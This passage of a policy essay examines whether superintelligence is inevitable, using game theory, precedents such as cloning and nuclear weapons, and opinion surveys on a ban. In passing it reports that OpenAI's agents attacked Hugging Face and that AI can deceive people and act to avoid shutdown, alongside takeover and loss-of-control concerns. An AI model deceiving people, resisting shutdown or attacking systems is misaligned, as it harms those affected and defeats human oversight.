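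An agreement could help even in the harsher version. Suppose its members could impose a penalty of 2 on any country that built. A country would then get 3 if it built alone and 0 if both built. Refraining would be better if the other country refrained, and no worse if it didn't. Early detection might work without any penalty. If inspectors noticed a violation soon enough for the other country to catch up, the violator would end up with 2, which is less than it would have got by keeping the agreement.

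More players make restraint harder. Suppose five companies face the payoffs of the stag hunt, and a single builder is enough to leave those who refrain with nothing. If each company thinks each of the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of refraining, it puts the chance that all four refrain at 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is just below the two-thirds threshold for refraining, so all five build, even though each considers the others very trustworthy. So it matters a good deal whether two companies or ten can build superintelligence.

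Which version is closer to reality depends on what the lone builder would get. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies a payoff of at least 5. MIRI fears that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, including whoever built it. If so, everyone would get 0 if anyone built it, and no country could gain by building it. Leaders act on the payoffs they believe in, so a government convinced of the danger might refrain even if it didn't trust its rival. Much of the disagreement about whether superintelligence is inevitable may be about how dangerous it is.

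### Earlier technologies

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many laboratories could then have tried to clone a person, and a few people badly wanted to. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had succeeded, but it never produced evidence. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a human baby, though Chinese researchers have since cloned monkeys. In 1997, someone could have argued that human cloning was inevitable because many could do it and someone would want to, but they would so far have been wrong.

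Governments gave up biological weapons less completely. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and the convention banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972 with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, as sceptics of unverified agreements would have expected. But most countries did without these weapons, and the United States did not resume production despite suspicions of Soviet cheating.

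Restraint failed with nuclear weapons. The United States began its bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but his colleagues carried on, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Americans had acted on a mistaken belief about their rival, as can happen in a stag hunt.

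Later events were more encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had built. Inspections helped limit the spread, as did American protection of allies that might otherwise have built their own.

| Technology | Gain from building when others refrain | Danger to the builder | Chance that others would notice |
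|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Very small | Prison in many countries | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | Limited, especially for a nuclear power | Infection of its own people | Low |
| Nuclear weapons | Large | Retaliation or a pre-emptive attack | High |
| Superintelligence | Possibly enormous, military and commercial | Loss of control, though experts disagree how likely | High while training needs huge data centres, lower later |

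Superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons in how much its builder could gain, and the profits companies expect from AI make restraint even harder. The success with cloning is therefore weak evidence that restraint would work for superintelligence, since nobody had much to gain by defecting. However, the danger to the builder is a reason to expect more restraint. Armies lost interest in biological weapons partly because germs might infect their own troops, and a superintelligence that nobody could control would be worse than useless to whoever built it.

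Amodei has used the nuclear comparison himself. In June he said governments should regulate AI models roughly as they regulate aircraft, with the power to block unsafe releases. He added that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials, and governments might then need more aggressive measures. Governments have restricted nuclear materials with considerable success, though most of those restrictions came after the first bombs.

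### Forecast and power

The inevitability claim is only a forecast if it would come true even if nobody believed it. It would in the version of the game where building alone has a payoff of 5, so someone who announces that both countries will build is reporting a fact about their incentives. In the stag hunt, the announcement can change the result. If an influential person persuades others that restraint is hopeless, and they therefore build or stop asking for a ban, that person has exercised power over them.

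The effect of calling AI unstoppable also depends on who says it. A blogger has little influence over whether anyone stops AI, but a president can propose laws, veto them and negotiate with China, so when he says "we can't stop it", he is partly announcing that he won't try. The same applies to Senator Blumenthal's prediction that a pause would not happen.

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable can be both a forecast and an exercise of power. An executive may sincerely believe, on reasonable evidence, that rivals will build superintelligence. When he says so in public, he gives those rivals another reason to expect that he will build it too, which makes everyone's forecast more accurate without any deception.

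Amodei's change of position partly tests whether AI can be slowed. In January 2026 he thought it untenable to slow AI substantially. In September he asked for a slower pace, and the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed within days. If they were sincere, each company was willing to slow down if the others would, which made their part of the problem more like a stag hunt than he had supposed. But the attack on Hugging Face may have changed what the companies wanted, so he could have been right about them in January. The governments' refusals fit his earlier pessimism better. To show that he exercised power through his January essay, a researcher would have to find people who gave up a demand to stop or slow AI because they believed him.

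## What the public wants, expects and says

Opinion surveys bear on both parts of the charge. They show how many people object to superintelligence, which matters for the first test of a nondecision. They also give some indication whether people who expect superintelligence have stopped objecting to it, though this is harder to measure because someone who has given up an objection won't report it.

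### Four states of opinion

One person might object to superintelligence and say so. Another might object but think it futile to say anything. A third might have come to accept it because it seemed unavoidable, which would be an adaptive preference, and a fourth might approve of it for reasons she has thought about. Asking four questions would largely distinguish these people.

| | Should companies build it? | Could governments prevent it? | Have you asked anyone to prevent it? | Would you want a ban if it worked? |
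|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and says so | No | Usually yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objects but thinks it futile | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has come to accept it | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Approves for reasons | Yes | Yes or no | No | No |

Most pollsters ask only whether companies should build advanced AI. A few also ask whether companies will, but that is a different question from whether governments could prevent it. A respondent who expects superintelligence may think it is inevitable because nobody could stop it, or may think that governments could stop it but won't try.

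Even the question that assumes a ban would work could miss people like Anna, the colleague who gave up wanting a ban. To identify them, a pollster would have to interview the same respondents for years and see whether their wishes changed after their expectations did.

### Objecting to superintelligence and expecting it anyway

The most direct evidence is in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarises a survey of 2,000 American adults. The institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published the results on 19 October 2025, three days before the Statement on Superintelligence. The full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), includes the descriptions that respondents read before answering.

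The survey defined expert-level AI as AI that would pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. Respondents were also told that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, that proponents expected enormous benefits from it, and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then said how they thought companies should develop each kind of AI, and whether they thought anyone would develop it.

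| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Expect that someone will develop it | 75% | 67% |
| Expect that something will prevent it | 15% | 23% |

The Future of Life Institute adds the first two rows together and reports that 64 per cent oppose superhuman AI unless it is proven safe. This fairly describes what people want now, and it nearly matches the Statement on Superintelligence, which also asks for a prohibition until certain conditions are met. But only the 30 per cent said no unconditionally to building superhuman AI. The rest of the 64 per cent could come to support it if researchers showed they could control it.

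Either figure satisfies the first test, which requires only that some people have a grievance. The smaller figures need some caution, because Bryson Gillette's summary puts support for developing expert-level AI under present conditions at just under 10 per cent, while its detailed breakdown gives 17 per cent.

Respondents also rated several general approaches to developing advanced AI. Seventy-three per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. People rated each approach separately, so they could support contradictory ones, and some evidently did. Among respondents who knew least about AI, heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular approaches, yet 39 per cent of them also supported unrestricted development.

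If 64 per cent of respondents object to developing superhuman AI now and 67 per cent expect someone to develop it, at least 31 per cent must do both, because the two figures add up to 131 per cent. Not all of them are resigned to it, since someone who wants companies to wait until superhuman AI is safe, and trusts them to do so, can expect it without feeling defeated.

About half of respondents expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and 57 per cent objected to developing it now. These shares add up to about 107 per cent, so at least about 7 per cent of respondents expected roughly what they opposed. The true share is probably much larger, because it would be that low only if everyone who did not object also expected minimal safeguards.

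Bryson Gillette also divided respondents by how accurately they judged what AI can already do. Of these groups, the one most confident that superhuman AI was coming objected to it most, the opposite of what should happen if people generally come to want what they expect.

| Knowledge of current AI | Expect superhuman AI | Object to developing it now | Support developing it now |
|---|---|---|---|
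| High (24% of respondents) | 77% | 72% | 13% |
| Moderate (61%) | 66% | 64% | 15% |
| Low (15%) | 54% | 49% | 23% |

The comparison is weaker than it looks. To score well, a respondent had to know, among other things, that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Anyone who believes that has a reason to worry, so the link between knowledge and objection is partly built into the score. By contrast, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development. Only 59 per cent of them expected superhuman AI, a smaller share than among people with a basic understanding. In this group too, lower expectations went with more approval, which is the opposite of what adaptation would produce.

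The descriptions may also have affected the answers about expectations. Respondents had just read that large companies were trying to build these systems, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months. Some people who had never considered the matter probably concluded as they read that the systems would be built. They would not have had time to adapt their wishes to that belief.

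### What a ban is up against

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy would place no requirements on AI systems and hold users responsible for anything illegal. Another would require companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make bioweapons. The third would make it "illegal for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved that it would be safe. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

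| Pair offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Support for the same ban was 63 per cent when the alternative was doing nothing and 21 per cent when it was guardrails. Romer and Rosenthal described this effect of the default. Guardrails beat both other policies, so a legislature that shared these voters' views and could amend freely would probably adopt them. An official could get a ban by allowing a vote only on a ban or nothing, or defeat it by adding guardrails to the ballot.

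Voters' opposition to data centres was also lower when guardrails were included. While 57 per cent preferred no local data centre to one without AI-specific rules, only 38 per cent preferred none to one with guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that support for a ban is more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition.

That seems right about the ban they offered, but it would have stopped a slightly better translation program as well as superintelligence, and nobody could choose to ban superintelligence alone. The guardrails were supposed to stop AI from "evading human control", so a voter who feared superintelligence could choose them in good faith.

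Another item in the AI Policy Institute's survey came closer to the question of whether to build. In it, 82 per cent of voters agreed that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it, and 8 per cent disagreed. At least 48 per cent of voters must therefore have both agreed with this and preferred guardrails to the ban, so choosing guardrails doesn't show that someone wants superintelligence.

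People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, so 82 per cent is probably too high. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard AI and other minds, found this effect when it surveyed Americans in 2023. 71 per cent said they supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37 per cent said they opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. Those figures add up to 108 per cent, even without the undecided. The same survey found 63 per cent in favour of banning AI smarter than humans. It had 1,099 respondents, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), and ran from May to July, only months after ChatGPT became popular.

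Each sponsor's headline result resembles the policy it favours. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition and stresses that most Americans would hold off on superhuman AI for now. The AI Policy Institute describes itself in *New Polling* (2026) as trying to convince policymakers and the public that government action on AI is urgent, and it stresses that a majority supports mandatory safety standards. The resemblance doesn't mean that either result is wrong. Sponsors naturally test the options they care about, and both organisations published enough detail for readers to see what they had left out.

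An opponent of regulation might have asked voters whether they would accept a delay in new medicines to avoid a danger that experts dispute. That question would be slanted too, but it would test whether people still object when reminded of what they might lose. Bryson Gillette's respondents did consider the benefits. Sixty-seven per cent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58 per cent thought the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Only 16 per cent wanted development to continue under present conditions, so many people must have seen good reasons for superhuman AI and still wanted companies to wait.

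### Dissatisfaction with governments

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has no policy on superintelligence to promote. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), it interviewed 1,330 Americans from a nationally representative panel in February and March. Only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, while 42 per cent expected a negative one. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 per cent of Republicans.

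Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little. Wanting regulation therefore doesn't mean that someone dislikes the technology, let alone that they want nobody to build a more powerful version. The survey did not ask about superintelligence.

The centre interviewed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July. Because the survey follows individuals, it could detect people adapting to AI, but Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows little sign that they did. In the later interviews, 68 per cent said the government had done too little and 39 per cent expected a negative effect, and neither share had changed by more than chance could explain. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area did rise by more than chance could explain, from 49 to 61 per cent. Four months is a short time,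 however, and people oppose data centres for local reasons such as the price of electricity.

The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, tested whether people support regulation only because they haven't heard the case against it. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured all five congressional proposals for domestic regulation that they were asked about. This suggests that their support is based more on reasons than on repeating a slogan.

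### Seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare pairs of invented proposals whose features vary independently and at random. A proposal might aim at safety or innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and operate nationally or internationally. This design lets researchers work out how much each feature affects people's choices.

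Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People with a high income, a good education and a professional or managerial job put less weight on safety than others did, which might matter if legislators mostly meet people like that.

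The inevitability argument relies heavily on what China would do, and the survey results are only modestly encouraging for supporters of a treaty. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Germans, Britons, Indians, Brazilians and South Africans preferred international regulation, but none of their countries leads in AI development.

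Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and every proposal was a way of governing AI in use. Someone who wanted no AI in weapons could express this only by giving both warfare proposals a low rating. This is reasonable in a study of regulation, but it repeats the pattern in the official agendas. Pollsters also control an agenda, because if they ask only about rules, the public will appear to want nothing else.

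### What changes people's answers

If others have shaped what people want, it should be possible to change people's opinions of AI by describing it differently. Three groups of researchers have tried this, with mixed results.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common complaint that journalists mislead the public by writing about AI as if it were a person. They gave participants seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Half read that nobody fully understands how the models "think"; the other half read "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, participants answered questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI. Among the 815 people who passed a reading test, the wording made little or no difference to their answers.

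A smaller group of 97 read articles that warned of catastrophe instead, and their views shifted substantially. So reading arguments in a single sitting can change opinions about AI, while a change of vocabulary has little immediate effect. Hou and colleagues point out that people meet such vocabulary every day for years, and an experiment of less than an hour can't measure the effect of that exposure.

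*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) also reports larger changes in beliefs than in policy preferences. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, some read about AI's environmental benefits, some read about its environmental harms, and others read nothing. Participants gave their views on scales from −100 to 100. Reading about the harms lowered their opinion of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, and reading about the benefits raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was 42 among those who read nothing. It was only 5 points higher among those who read about the harms and 4 points lower among those who read about the benefits, though the second difference could be due to chance. Results were almost the same whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

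These results are some evidence against the idea that a few well-placed stories could persuade the public to stop wanting limits on AI. People readily gave up a belief about electricity use but mostly kept their opinion about what governments should do. However, environmental regulation is very different from a ban on superintelligence, and few people have held an opinion about superintelligence for long.

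Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for stronger AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 respondents in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to see which might move people to act. Warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate an AI takeover to their own lives.

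This is awkward for campaigners against superintelligence, because extinction is their main argument. A worried parent may join a campaign to keep chatbots away from teenagers, and the politicians who respond to her will write rules for chatbots. She may also sincerely fear advanced AI more generally, but the politicians don't hear about that.

### Does expecting something make people like it?

No published experiment seems to have varied how inevitable people think advanced AI is and then measured whether they want it. The nearest evidence comes from psychologists who study how people come to terms with political outcomes. Many of them use system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to think well of the social, economic and political systems they depend on. *Trust as a mechanism of system justification* explains that this motive can lead people to defend an inequality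 that harms them.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) ran the classic experiment shortly before the 2000 American presidential election. They told participants different things about how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, then asked how desirable each man's presidency would be. Democrats and Republicans both rated a presidency as more desirable when they believed it was more likely, even if it was the other party's, but people without a party preference did not. A second study, in which students considered a change in tuition fees, also found that likelihood affected desirability mainly when people had something at stake.

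Kristin Laurin (2018) found that people viewed an expected change more favourably once it took effect. She compared attitudes in the days just before and just after three changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new limits on where people could smoke in Ontario, and the inauguration of Donald Trump. People had known for some time that each change was coming, so its likelihood hardly altered over those days. In Ontario, smokers' memories also shifted, and they recalled having smoked less in the places where they no longer could.

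Both studies support Lukes's claim that people may come to value what they cannot change, and Elster's claim that this can happen without anyone arranging it. It is less clear how far the findings apply to superintelligence. An election produces a winner on a known date and voters must live with the result within weeks, but superintelligence has no date. Half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had seldom or only occasionally thought about AI's long-term effects, so if rationalisation requires a personal stake, many people may not yet care enough to rationalise. Those most likely to do so would be people already deeply involved, including AI company employees and AI safety researchers.

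Laurin's result also suggests that most of the adaptation would come later. People can already adapt to chatbots, because they exist. If a company built a superintelligence and nothing terrible happened at first, opposition might fall within days, and a pollster could then mistake relief for consent. But two of Laurin's three cases were prohibitions, so people who opposed a ban on superintelligence might also find it sensible soon after governments imposed it. Public acceptance of a ban would therefore be no better evidence of free choice than public acceptance of superintelligence.

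A cheap experiment could directly test whether people who are told that powerful AI is inevitable come to want it or just see no point in objecting. Researchers could give one group Amodei's argument from January 2026 that nobody can stop powerful AI, and another group the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, which explains how governments might. Both are real arguments by informed people, so the researchers wouldn't need to deceive participants. They would then ask participants whether superintelligence is desirable and whether they would sign a petition against it. If the people who read Amodei liked superintelligence more than the other group did, their wants would have adapted to what they thought was inevitable. If they disliked it just as much but were less willing to sign, they would still object but think it futile to act. The researchers would also have to check that readers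 were responding to the claim about inevitability, since Amodei also writes about benefits and dangers.

### Shaped wants or unheard objections

The existing surveys fit the idea that people consciously object to advanced AI better than the idea that their wants have been shaped to accept it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. The remaining 36 per cent must include anyone whose wants had fully adapted to it, as well as everyone who approves of it for good reasons or has no opinion. If believing that superintelligence is coming had stopped most people from objecting, there could not be so many who both expected it and objected.

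Partial adaptation could be more common. Some people who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe might prefer that nobody ever build it, but ask for safety because it seems the most they can get. They would give the same answers as people who sincerely want safe superintelligence. The question about a ban that worked might distinguish the two groups, but no pollster appears to have asked it.

Campaigners against superintelligence also try to shape opinion, and objections can be shaped just as much as approval. The warnings of catastrophe that Hou and colleagues used moved their readers more than ordinary articles did, and some people presumably object to superintelligence because they have read similar warnings or watched films about murderous machines. By the standard applied to the companies, campaigners are exercising power if they mislead people and persuading them if they give good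 reasons.

Few of these objectors have done much about it. Thirty per cent of American adults is roughly 80 million people, and only a tiny fraction of that number signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Signing took a minute and carried little risk for most of them, so fear can't explain much of the difference. Many had surely never heard of the statement. Others may have thought signing was pointless or cared more about other things, since AI ranks low among the problems people name. Nobody has asked those who didn't sign why they didn't.

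## Other explanations, and reasons for leaving the question off the agenda

Legislatures might have neglected superintelligence even if no company or official had blocked discussion of it, in which case the charge of nondecision would fail the fourth test. Voters may not press politicians about AI, and lawmakers may not know how to define what to ban. Officials may have considered and rejected a ban, or the people who want restraint may be too scattered to demand it.

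### A poor issue to campaign on

Parties in Europe and the United States say little about AI in their programmes or on social media. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested a possible reason. They ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read an invented politician's promise that automation and AI would bring growth and new jobs. Others read that the technology would destroy jobs, others read a balanced statement, and a control group read nothing.

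In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition on the subject. The gloomy statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The hopeful statement reduced willingness to sign by 3 points, and the balanced one by 3.5. The statements mostly affected people who had started with a different view, which brought opinions closer together. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have little reason to campaign on AI. Parties also can't yet tell who will gain or lose from AI, so they don't know whom to appeal to.

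If low salience explains the silence, parties should be quiet about AI even where there is no powerful AI company to offend. Parties should instead be quietest where the companies are strongest if the companies are suppressing the question, as Crenson found with industries that had a reputation for power. The evidence favours low salience. Germany and Italy have no company close to building superintelligence, yet voters there reacted much as Americans did. The legislators who have introduced bans are in Britain and the United States, where the leading companies do much of their research.

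However, the experiment was about jobs and automation, not superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any effect on the policies people wanted. Three paragraphs from an invented politician are a poor test of what a long campaign could do. Low salience can also result from power. Smoke was not a salient issue in Gary for years, probably in part because of U.S. Steel's reputation. Low salience explains fairly well why few politicians raise the question of whether to build advanced AI, but it explains less about what happens to a bill once it is introduced.

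### Nothing definite to ban

The Sanders and Casar bill and the Sobel bill would both ban superintelligence, but they define it differently. A developer might also reach superintelligence through many small improvements to a lawful model, none of which would force a legislature to decide whether to allow it.

If vagueness is the obstacle, we would expect lawmakers to regulate only what they can measure. Companies that wanted to suppress the question would have no reason to accept a measurable limit more readily than a vague one. The European Union's AI Act fits the vagueness explanation, since it attaches duties to the amount of computation used to train a model rather than to the model's intelligence, which officials can't measure.

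Legislators have set precise limits on gradual processes before. A human embryo on its fifteenth day differs little from one on its fourteenth, yet Parliament wrote the Warnock committee's 14-day limit on embryo research into law in 1990. Scher and colleagues propose a similarly simple limit on computing. Lawmakers also usually argue over definitions after they have taken up a subject, so the difficulty of defining superintelligence is more likely to lead to a clumsy bill than to prevent a debate.

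The lack of an obvious moment for a decision is a more serious difficulty. Gary's air also became dirty gradually, and the city acted only after a higher level of government threatened to act. A shock can also prompt a decision. Sanders proposed his ban about six weeks after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, though he may have been planning it anyway.

### Heard and rejected

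British ministers refused to back Sobel's bill and Trump refused to slow AI development, so some officials have considered and rejected such demands. Other politicians had judged the danger too remote. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from nearer dangers, such as cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee thought a catastrophe less likely than these but did not rule one out, because dangerous capabilities might spread rapidly and uncontrollably and nobody had early-warning indicators for this.

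Officials who reject a demand on its merits usually say why and should reconsider if the facts change, while those who want to bury it would rather not discuss it, and new evidence of danger would give them more to keep out of discussion. The British and American governments refused publicly and gave reasons, but it is less clear whether anyone reconsidered. After the attack on Hugging Face, both governments took or explored narrower measures, none of which stops anyone from building superintelligence, so officials may have revised their view of the danger but not of a ban.

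Rejection on the merits explains the conduct of the two governments better than suppression does, but it explains less about legislatures. The Lords committee was judging how likely a catastrophe was, not whether to prohibit superintelligence, and a member who thought a catastrophe unlikely could still want a ban because so much is at stake. Neither Congress nor the House of Commons has voted on such a ban.

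### Many people, each with a little at stake

Restraint has the same political weakness as clean air, because many people gain a little while the burden falls on a few companies. The petitions that Battiston and colleagues offered show how little people do even for causes they favour. About 43 per cent of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 per cent did so on the petition website. Nobody had threatened them, though some probably gave up because the link came on the last screen of a long survey.

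If the question is off the agenda only because opponents of superintelligence are poorly organised, a few paid campaigners should be able to bring it to legislators quickly. If someone is suppressing it, even well-organised campaigners should meet resistance. ControlAI's success in getting speeches and a bill in Westminster supports the first explanation, at least up to that stage.

A follower of Schattschneider could answer that a political system is already biased if it responds to concentrated interests but not scattered ones. Weak organisation would then be part of the nondecision rather than an alternative explanation. But almost every widely shared interest is hard to organise, so this standard makes nondecisions too easy to prove. A researcher should have to name a rule that makes organising harder or widens the disadvantage, such as the American law on super PACs.

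Low salience, vagueness, rejection on the merits and weak organisation may all help keep a ban off the agenda, and any one of them might be enough. They explain least well why Fiefia's bill died in Utah, since it had a clear purpose, a committed sponsor and a committee's unanimous support. But that bill was about safety plans, and no bill on whether to build superintelligence has got that far and then failed, so researchers have no comparable case in which to rule out neglect.

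### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics of the AI industry make the opposite accusation, that people who warn of extinction control the agenda and so governments neglect the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, whose editors called frightening stories about existential risk "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives examples of those risks, including racist policing, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and traumatic, low-paid work done for OpenAI by contractors in Kenya. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that talk of extinction draws investment into the digital economy while people in the global South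 bear the costs.

These critics easily meet the first test, since the people harmed have real grievances, but they have more trouble showing that authorities ignored those grievances. Oldenburg and Papyshev agree that predictions of doom shift governments' attention towards speculative dangers. But they write that scholars of present harms informed the EU's AI Act, which concentrates on such harms. American states have also passed many AI laws, presumably most of them about systems already in use. The accusation fits 2023 best. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing existential risk before the Bletchley summit that year. Even then, the people who feared extinction did not get governments to discuss whether to build advanced AI.

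The third test requires an obstacle, and Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins describe several in Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022). Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, over a paper criticising the huge datasets behind language models (Google said she had resigned). The ethicist Wendell Wallach said that organisers had excluded him from key events for raising ethical choices. Other insiders told Kaspersen and Leins that they kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. These accounts are decent evidence that someone obstructed criticism of present harms. But Kaspersen and Leins blame companies and others with an interest in the technology, and none of their examples involves a warning about extinction.

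Experiments can partly answer whether present harms would get more attention without such warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either about extinction, about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction raised people's estimate of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, the same headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result fell just short of significance after a correction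 for the number of hypotheses tested, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the study leaves open what happens to funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas. Participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, but ministers at a summit have limited time and must choose which dangers to discuss first. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, therefore goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

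It is also unclear whether talk of extinction brought investment in AI or followed it. Critics say that such talk brings hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which sped up development and made people worry about extinction. Concern about extinction also doesn't have to compete with concern about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential dangers worse. For example, a public divided by misinformation might cope badly with a pandemic.

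A researcher could look for evidence of displacement by comparing how a ministry or research funder divided its money before and after 2023. Without such evidence, the accusation against those who warn of extinction is harder to support than the charge about superintelligence, because legislatures have passed laws on present harms but none on whether to build it.

### Holmes on useful silence

Even a proven nondecision might be justified. In *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission*, Holmes (1988) defends gag rules, which deliberately keep divisive subjects out of debate. His first example is old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who avoid the subject of Israel because they want to stay friends. He adds that no group can discuss everything at once, and that one bitter subject may take up all its attention or offend some members so badly that they stop cooperating.

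Religion is the best-known political example. Klosko's review *Liberalism and Pluralism* (1996), which covers Holmes's later book, explains that Western societies freed themselves to pursue other questions by removing religious ones from public policy. Holmes traces the reasoning to Jean Bodin, who wrote during the sixteenth-century French wars of religion, when Catholics and Protestants could neither agree nor wipe each other out. The state could keep the peace and turn to other business if it stopped trying to impose one faith.

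Leaving a divisive question off the agenda is fair only if both sides can tolerate what happens in the meantime. Catholics and Protestants can each practice their own faith when a state stops legislating about religion. People also disagree deeply about superintelligence, but if a legislature stays silent about it, those who want it can build it, and those who don't have to live with the result.

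The US House of Representatives once imposed silence about slavery without such a truce. *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003) describes how the American Anti-Slavery Society began flooding Congress with petitions in 1835, mostly asking it to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia. In 1836 the House voted 117 to 68 to set aside every petition about slavery without printing it, sending it to a committee or taking any other action. The committee that proposed this said it wanted to restore "tranquility to the public mind", and white politicians may have gained some tranquillity, but enslaved people remained enslaved.

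The rule did not even keep the peace for long. Jenkins and Stewart conclude in a later paper, *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), that it backfired because opponents persuaded white northerners that it attacked their own right to petition. The society grew from more than 400 chapters in 1835 to more than 2,000 in 1840, though it had been growing quickly before the rule. The philosopher Robert Talisse gives a general reason to expect such trouble, arguing that when people have to leave their deepest commitments out of public debate, they tend to discuss them only with people who agree, and become more extreme.

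Holmes's argument works better for a single meeting. American and Chinese diplomats arranging to warn each other about AI incidents might reasonably avoid discussing a ban if raising it could wreck the talks. Holmes claims only that avoiding a difficult subject saves everyone's attention "at least for the time being". The diplomats' silence would also do less harm if Congress took up the question meanwhile.

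### Secrets and experts

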